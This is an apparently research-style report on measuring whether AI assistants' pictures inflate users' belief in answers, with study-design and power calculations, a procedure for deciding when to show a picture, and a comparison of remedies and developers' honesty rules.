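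A simple way to test the effect of a picture is to show people the text, ask for a judgment, then add the picture and ask again. Cohen and colleagues did something similar with 27 people solving visual puzzles. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when people saw the AI's answer, and was 49% when they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. This method separates the effect of the answer from the effect of the explanation, but if only the picture changes between two identical questions, people will easily guess what the study is about.

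### A mix of answers or one policy for each person

In the first part, a computer randomly assigns the four versions for each participant, so everyone sees 14 answers of each kind. This is the more sensitive way to detect the effect of a picture when participants also see plain answers.

The first part doesn't show what would happen if a company illustrated every answer, because photos had no detectable effect in the experiments by Newman and colleagues in which each person saw only claims with photos or only claims without them. The second part therefore assigns each person to one of three policies: no pictures, a picture with every answer, or pictures only where the model adds them. The text of the answers is the same in all three groups. Ideally, people would use the assistant over several days, as real users do.

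### When the model chooses what to illustrate

Real assistants choose which answers to illustrate, so the third policy is the most realistic, but its results are the easiest to misread. Suppose that people believe 80% of gardening answers and 70% of medical ones, with or without pictures, and that the assistant illustrates 80 of 100 gardening answers but only 20 of 100 medical ones. People will then believe 78% of the illustrated answers and 72% of the plain ones. The pictures seem to add six points, but the difference comes entirely from the mix of topics.

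These figures are invented, but real ratings also vary by topic. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who saw a confidence level rated medical answers about 0.14 points lower than gardening or mathematical ones on a five-point scale. That is nearly as large as the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers. Difficulty also skews the comparison. If the model mostly illustrates easy questions, people will believe the illustrated answers more because they already know the facts.

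The evaluator compares belief in the same answers between two groups, one that saw the pictures the model chose to add and one that saw no pictures. For the answers the model illustrated, this shows whether the pictures increased belief. The same comparison for the answers it left plain shows whether people trust a plain answer less when other answers have pictures.

The evaluator should also report how often the illustrated answers are right and how often the plain ones are. If the model mostly illustrates answers it gets right, a picture is a weak sign of accuracy even when it shows nothing relevant, and users would be justified in believing illustrated answers slightly more.

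### How many people and how many answers

In King-Nyberg's simulations, a study needed 245 to 255 people, each judging 28 claims with a photo and 28 without, to have a 90% chance of detecting a photo effect of about d = 0.2. With 14 answers per version, each person's result is noisier, so the study needs about 350 people.

Even 350 is too few, because it treats the answers as if they were the only ones that mattered. An evaluator wants to know about the answers the assistant will give next month, and the ones in the test are only a sample of those. As *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* explains, ordinary power calculations ignore this source of variation. The uncertainty in the average picture effect is roughly

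SE² = σ²(answers) / m + σ²(people) / n,

where SE is the standard error, m is the number of answers and n is the number of people. In King-Nyberg's data, the true effect of a photo varied between claims with a standard deviation of about six percentage points. The results of individual people, including chance, would vary by about 23 points with 14 answers per version. A 90% chance of detecting a four-point effect requires a standard error of about 1.23 points. With 112 answers, that takes about 440 people.

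Adding people can't make up for having too few answers. Warren and colleagues tested 5,151 people but used only three questions. If a picture experiment also used only three, the first term alone would give a standard error of about 3.5 points. The experiment would then detect a four-point effect only about one time in five, even with an unlimited number of people.

| Comparison | Answers | People needed for 90% power |
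|---|---|---|
| Two versions, 28 answers each, answers treated as fixed | 56 | About 250 |
| Two of the four versions, right and wrong answers together | 112 | About 440 |
| Two of the four versions, wrong answers only | 56 | About 1,000 |
| Two policies, d = 0.2, answers treated as fixed | Any | About 525 in each group |
| Two policies, d = 0.2, ten answers per person from the full set | 112 | About 640 in each group |

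With ten answers per person, a d of 0.2 in the policy comparison is a difference of about four percentage points. Detecting a two-point difference would take at least four times as many people. The policy experiment may well need that many, since Newman and colleagues' results for people who saw only one kind of claim are compatible with anything from no effect to a three-point rise.

All of these figures except the 525 are based on the variation in trivia experiments. A pilot with about 50 people would show how much belief in the assistant's answers varies, and the evaluator could then redo the calculation. Recruiting extra people would also be wise, because Yazan and colleagues had to exclude 32 of their 231 participants.

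### Reporting bias, discrimination and calibration

An average accuracy score can leave out most of the important information. Irons and colleagues gave some participants the full article to check the AI's answers against, and others an AI-written explanation of each answer. About 70% of the AI's answers were right. The table shows the results, with the last four rows calculated from the group averages.

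| | Full article | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 86% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 87% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 60% |
| Response bias (c) | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The two groups did not differ significantly in correct judgments and were about equally confident. But people with the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers, mainly because they were more willing to accept answers in general. The group with the full article still accepted a quarter of the wrong answers, even though its overall acceptance rate of 72% nearly matched the 70% of answers that were right.

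A single statistical model can estimate the effect of pictures on both bias and discrimination. Let P be the chance that a person calls an answer true. Let R be +½ for a right answer and −½ for a wrong one, and let V be 1 with a picture and 0 without. Then

z(P) = b₀ + b₁R + b₂V + b₃RV.

Without a picture, c is −b₀ and d′ is b₁. Adding a picture changes c by −b₂ and d′ by b₃. A positive b₂ with a b₃ near zero would be the usual truthiness effect, while a negative b₃ would mean that pictures make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

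The model should let all four numbers differ between people, and let b₀ and b₂ differ between answers. Yazan and colleagues let starting levels differ between people and between questions, but assumed that the chatbot's warmth had the same effect on every question. For pictures, that assumption would make the result look more certain than it is.

The evaluator should report calibration separately. This can be done by taking all the judgments people made with, say, 80% confidence and counting how many were correct, first for routine questions and then for uncertain ones. Half the answers in the test are wrong, which is far more than most assistants get wrong in use, so the results need reweighting to match the assistant's real error rate.

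Reporting these measures separately also makes studies easier to compare. Pak and colleagues found that a polite chatbot made people slightly better at detecting wrong answers and more cautious about accepting answers, whereas Yazan and colleagues found that a warm chatbot made people agree with wrong answers more often. Politeness and warmth are different styles, and it would be rash to predict a new style's effect without testing it.

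### How the test can go wrong

| Fault | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling effect | People believe nearly all the plain answers, and pictures change little | Add more uncertain answers and compare shifts in c |
| Only wrong answers | Anything that makes people suspicious looks like an improvement | Include as many right answers as wrong ones |
| Pictures that leak the answer | A photo of the subject raises belief in right answers and lowers it in wrong ones | Test the pictures beforehand and replace those that help |
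| Participants guess the purpose | Many say at the end that the study was about pictures, and the effect is larger among them | Describe the study as a general test of an assistant, and vary other features too |
| Preference in place of belief | Ratings of appeal or helpfulness rise, but true/false answers don't change | Judge the result by the true/false answers |
| Feedback after every answer | People become more or less trusting as the session goes on | Reveal the wrong answers only at the end |

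Users' preferences can be a poor guide to what reduces overreliance. In a study with 214 participants, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that made people think harder about an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, but users found it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed.

Rules for excluding careless participants can also distort the result. Yazan and colleagues removed people who finished in under five minutes and had agreed with the chatbot every time. Some were probably not reading, but others may have been the trusting users the study was about. An evaluator should instead exclude people who fail questions about what the answer said, whether or not they believed it.

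### Deciding in advance what counts as harm

Unless the evaluator decides how to interpret the results before collecting data, a company can present almost any outcome as good news. It can describe a rise in belief as greater trust, and the lack of a significant change as proof of safety.

The main comparison should be between people who saw pictures chosen by the model and people who saw none. It should use their final judgments on uncertain questions, made after they have had the chance to check. The evaluator decides beforehand, for each topic, how much worse it is to believe a wrong answer than to fail to believe a right one. The evaluator then uses this ratio and the assistant's real error rate to convert the changes in belief into a single net loss, as in the earlier risk calculation. The pictures count as harmful if the whole 95% confidence interval for the net loss is above zero,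 and as beneficial if it is all below zero. If the interval includes zero, the result is inconclusive.

Some topics need a stricter rule. For drug doses, an evaluator might count any rise of two percentage points or more in belief in wrong answers as harm, no matter how much belief in right answers also rose. Ruling out such a rise is harder than detecting a typical effect. Even if the pictures had no effect on average, a test would need nearly 80 wrong answers about drug doses to have a 90% chance of ruling out a rise that large, however many people took part.

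## Deciding when an assistant should show a picture

A good test shows a company whether its pictures do harm on average, but a person or the model still has to decide whether to show each picture, often for a question that no test included. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a problem that the research gives reason to expect.

1. Is the claim well supported? The best sign is a reliable source that states it. Getting the same answer every time is a weaker sign, because a model can repeat a mistake. If support is weak, admit the uncertainty in the text and leave the picture out, unless it would help the user check the claim.
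2. Does the picture help the user understand or do something? The help should be easy to name, such as finding a part or recognising a plant. Making the page more attractive doesn't count. If the picture doesn't help, leave it out.
3. Could the user mistake it for evidence? This is likely if it looks like a recording or a measurement, but the assistant would have produced the same picture had the claim been false. If there is no such risk, show it.
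4. Would a plainer picture do the same job? If so, use a line drawing or a map, for example. If not, leave the picture out.

### How much support is enough

How sure the model needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the earlier risk calculation, q was the chance that an answer is false, and k was how many times worse it is to believe a false answer than to miss a true one. That calculation assumed that a picture only raises belief, and does so equally for true and false answers.

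A useful picture can justify more risk. Let e be the rise in belief that it causes, and let b be the average value of its help, measured so that missing a true answer costs 1. The picture is worth showing if

b > e[kq − (1 − q)].

If a picture raises belief by four percentage points, the answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a false belief is nine times as bad as a missed true answer, the right-hand side is 0.04 × (1.8 − 0.8), or 0.04. The picture then only has to do as much good as getting one more true answer believed every 25 times it appears. A decent repair diagram should easily be that useful, but a photo that helps nobody isn't. If a false belief were 100 times as bad, as it might be for a drug dose, the right-hand side would be 0.77, and few pictures would be useful enough.

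The truthiness effect is small, so some doubt about an answer isn't enough reason for an assistant to leave out a really helpful picture. This argument is weaker for realistic scenes, which might raise belief in false answers more than in true ones.

### How much pictures help

There is little recent evidence that an assistant's pictures improve understanding. Taneja and colleagues found no significant improvement in students' problem-solving, though a study of 30 people could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. Dragicevic and Jansen's bar charts seemed to reduce errors, but most of the reductions were too small to be conclusive. Neither study involved a task like finding a part on a machine, where a picture has a more obvious advantage over words.

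Pictures may also help people remember whether a claim is true. Pulm and colleagues recommend using photos in feedback because participants who were told whether trivia statements were true learned more when the feedback included a photo. However, feedback also made participants lean more towards answering "true".

An assistant could follow their advice when it corrects a common myth, even though Kessler and Bachmann found that pictures did not make corrections more convincing at first. The benefit depends on the correction being right. The researchers knew which trivia statements were true, but an assistant might wrongly correct a user and add a photo that makes the mistake easier to remember. A single experiment justifies testing such photos but not adding them everywhere.

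### A thermometer, a bicycle and a bridge

Asking whether a picture helps offers some protection when a model is confident but wrong. Suppose an assistant is about to answer that the liquid metal in a thermometer is magnesium. The best remedy is to look it up. If it doesn't, and the model is confident, the claim will wrongly pass as well supported. But a photo of a thermometer would still fail the next step, whether the picture helps, because it doesn't show which metal is in the tube and most people already know what a thermometer looks like. The assistant should answer in text, as it should when it gives the right answer, mercury.

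Whether to show a picture can depend on the question. If someone finds an old thermometer and asks whether it contains mercury, a photo of a silvery column next to a red one would help, because mercury is silvery and the red liquid is usually dyed alcohol.

The case for a picture is much stronger for a bicycle repair, such as threading a new chain through the rear derailleur, the mechanism that moves the chain between gears. The assistant can base its answer on the manufacturer's manual, and the chain's path around two small wheels is awkward to describe in words. Few people would mistake a line drawing for a recording. But the arrows in the drawing are also instructions, so the assistant has to check them against the manual as carefully as its sentences.

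A simple drawing is better for showing how to thread a bicycle chain than a realistic picture, which might seem to show the user's own bicycle and might include details that the image generator invented. The user can check the drawing against the real chain, and a badly threaded chain will probably rub or jam straight away. A mistake in a brake diagram is more dangerous because the rider might not discover it until they are riding on a hill, so the assistant should use the manufacturer's diagram for brakes instead of generating one.

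Suppose people online report a bridge collapse that no official or news organisation has confirmed, and a user asks what happened. A realistic generated image of the broken bridge would fail every step. The claim is poorly supported, and the image adds no information about what happened. It also looks like a news photo, even though the generator would have produced the same image if the bridge were still standing.

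A map would be more useful because it would help the user plan another route without looking like proof of a collapse. It might still make the report slightly more believable by making the collapse easier to imagine, so the text should state clearly that the collapse is unconfirmed. Labelling a picture of the collapse as AI-generated would not be enough, because labels only partly reduce belief and can make people trust unlabelled pictures more. If officials later confirm the collapse, the assistant can show a real photo with its source and date.

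### Pictures as a sign of confidence

A company might prefer a simpler rule and illustrate only the answers the model is confident about. Users could then learn to treat a picture as a sign that the answer is right.

Suppose an assistant gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and adds pictures to 810 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. About 98% of the answers with pictures are then right, compared with 53% of those without. A right answer is 4.5 times as likely as a wrong one to have a picture, so users have good reason to trust answers with pictures more.

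Treating a picture as a sign that an answer is right would mislead users on subjects where the model's confidence is unreliable. For example, perhaps only 60% of its answers about rare medicines are right, and it illustrates 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a picture should then raise a user's confidence in an answer from 60% to about 63%. A user who gives the picture as much weight as on other subjects would be 87% sure.

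Any procedure that withholds pictures from doubtful claims, including the one above, has this problem. Leaving out unhelpful pictures doesn't solve it. If doing so removes the same proportion of pictures from right and wrong answers, the remaining pictures are just as strong a signal as before.

Stating the model's confidence in words is a better solution. Readers who know the model's confidence learn nothing more from the presence of a picture. But this fails if the stated confidence is also wrong, so the company should also compare the accuracy of answers with and without pictures, separately for each subject.

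### Comparing the remedies

Leaving out a picture is the only certain way to remove its influence. The other remedies keep the picture and are meant to reduce the harm, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

| Remedy | Closest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No picture with uncertain claims | Photos raise belief by about four percentage points on average in trivia experiments | Depends on the model recognising its uncertainty, and makes pictures a sign of confidence |
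| Diagrams in place of realistic scenes | People believed false headlines more when they rated the pictures as realistic or as strong evidence | Nobody assigned the realistic pictures at random, and a wrong diagram can still mislead |
| A caption saying what the picture does not show | Labels on AI-generated pictures lower belief | The labels also lowered belief in true claims, and no experiment here tested such a caption |
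| Stated confidence | A high rather than a low rating raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale | The rating was equally persuasive when the answer was wrong |
| A prompt to inspect the picture | Belief in false headlines was 0.27 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 | The comparison was between two separate experiments |

A caption for the thermometer photo might read "This photo does not show which metal is in the tube". That should help someone who takes the photo as evidence. It may not help someone who believes the claim because the photo made it easier to imagine, since they can still see the photo. The caption should also avoid repeating the claim, because repetition can raise belief.

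#### Stated confidence

Warren and colleagues tested several ways of showing confidence, including the words "high" or "low", the figures 85% or 30%, and phrases such as "Plant experts agree". The gap of 0.15 points between high and low ratings is about 0.16 standard deviations, and a typical photo effect is about 0.08 by the rough conversion used earlier for video. If half the gap came from low ratings making people more doubtful, a low rating would roughly cancel the effect of a typical photo, but nobody has tested the two together.

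People also disagree about what a confidence rating means. In interviews with eight users, some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, which would be a reason not to check it again. If a rating appears beside a picture, some users might think it describes the picture. It would be safer to put the rating next to the claim and explain it briefly, such as "I found no source for this dose".

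Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence ratings should err on the low side, partly because when people learned whether an answer was right, their trust fell further if the rating had been high. That may only be because their trust was higher to begin with. However, the researchers also cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

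#### Inspecting the picture

The evidence for prompting people to inspect pictures comes from *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*. In the main experiment, people had to inspect and rate each picture before rating their belief in its headline. Their average belief in the false headlines was 4.14 out of 10. In a supplementary experiment, another 150 people rated their belief without inspecting the pictures first, and their average for the false headlines was 4.41. Average belief in the true headlines was almost the same in both groups, at 4.81 and 4.78.

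This pattern is promising, because a remedy should lower belief in false claims without affecting belief in true ones. But people were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A generally more sceptical group would also have believed the true headlines less, which did not happen. A group with better digital skills, however, could have produced this pattern, since people with higher digital literacy in the main experiment were better at telling true headlines from false ones. The main experiment also excluded 20 people who did not return a week later, which may have left a more conscientious group.

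The analysis probably makes the result look more certain than it is, because it allowed for differences in how trusting people are but not in how well they tell true headlines from false ones. The inspection group had also seen every headline once before, and repetition usually raises belief, so the comparison may understate the benefit of inspecting the pictures. Guo and colleagues call the finding preliminary and suggest comparing a prompt to examine the picture with a prompt to check the text. A single experiment that randomly assigned people to one of these prompts or to no prompt would settle much of the doubt.

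Even a clear benefit for headlines might not carry over to assistants. In this study, spotting a fake picture was a good way to spot a false headline, but it wouldn't reveal which of an assistant's answers are wrong. A genuine photo of a thermometer has no flaws to find, so looking at it longer might only give people more time to notice details that seem to support the claim.

Another option is to warn people about the photo effect, but tests of such a warning are hard to find. If the fluency explanation is right, a warning might work, because people often discount a feeling of ease once they know that something irrelevant caused it. The closest evidence is about fake pictures and comes from another 2025 study, by Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, which Guo and colleagues cite. Its title reports that specific media literacy tips made people better at judging AI-generated visual misinformation.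 Those tips might not help with a real photo that isn't evidence for the claim.

### What developers' rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) has the more detailed rules on false impressions. Anthropic wants Claude never to try to create them, whether through false statements or subtler means such as selective emphasis and misleading hints. It also wants Claude to avoid conveying more confidence than it has or using persuasion techniques that exploit psychological biases. The honesty section does not mention pictures.

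The rule about conveying too much confidence applies to pictures more easily than the ban on deception does. The ban covers what Claude tries to do, and a model that adds a thermometer photo to brighten up a page isn't trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic also limits its honesty rules to sincere assertions. A drawing with the bulb labelled "magnesium" clearly asserts something, but it is debatable whether a plain photo of a thermometer does.

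Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user or business asks it to do. An assistant would therefore need a better reason to add a realistic scene unprompted than to draw one on request. Anthropic also warns against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, which is a reason not to remove every picture.

OpenAI revised its rules in October, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five values in the new version is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The article mentions no specific rule about false impressions or pictures. The previous year's edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), describes images as something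 a message can contain and image generation as a tool, and it typically leaves the choice of tool to the assistant. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. If pictures count as style, this could lead the assistant to show more of them, because people like visual answers. But OpenAI also warns against optimising for immediate approval, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, and asks the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information.

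Anthropic's definition of deception similarly covers false beliefs that people would not consent to if they understood what was happening. Both suggest asking whether users would still want a picture if they knew where it came from and what it could not show. A cyclist would still want the chain diagram, but someone asking about the bridge would probably not want an invented picture of its collapse.
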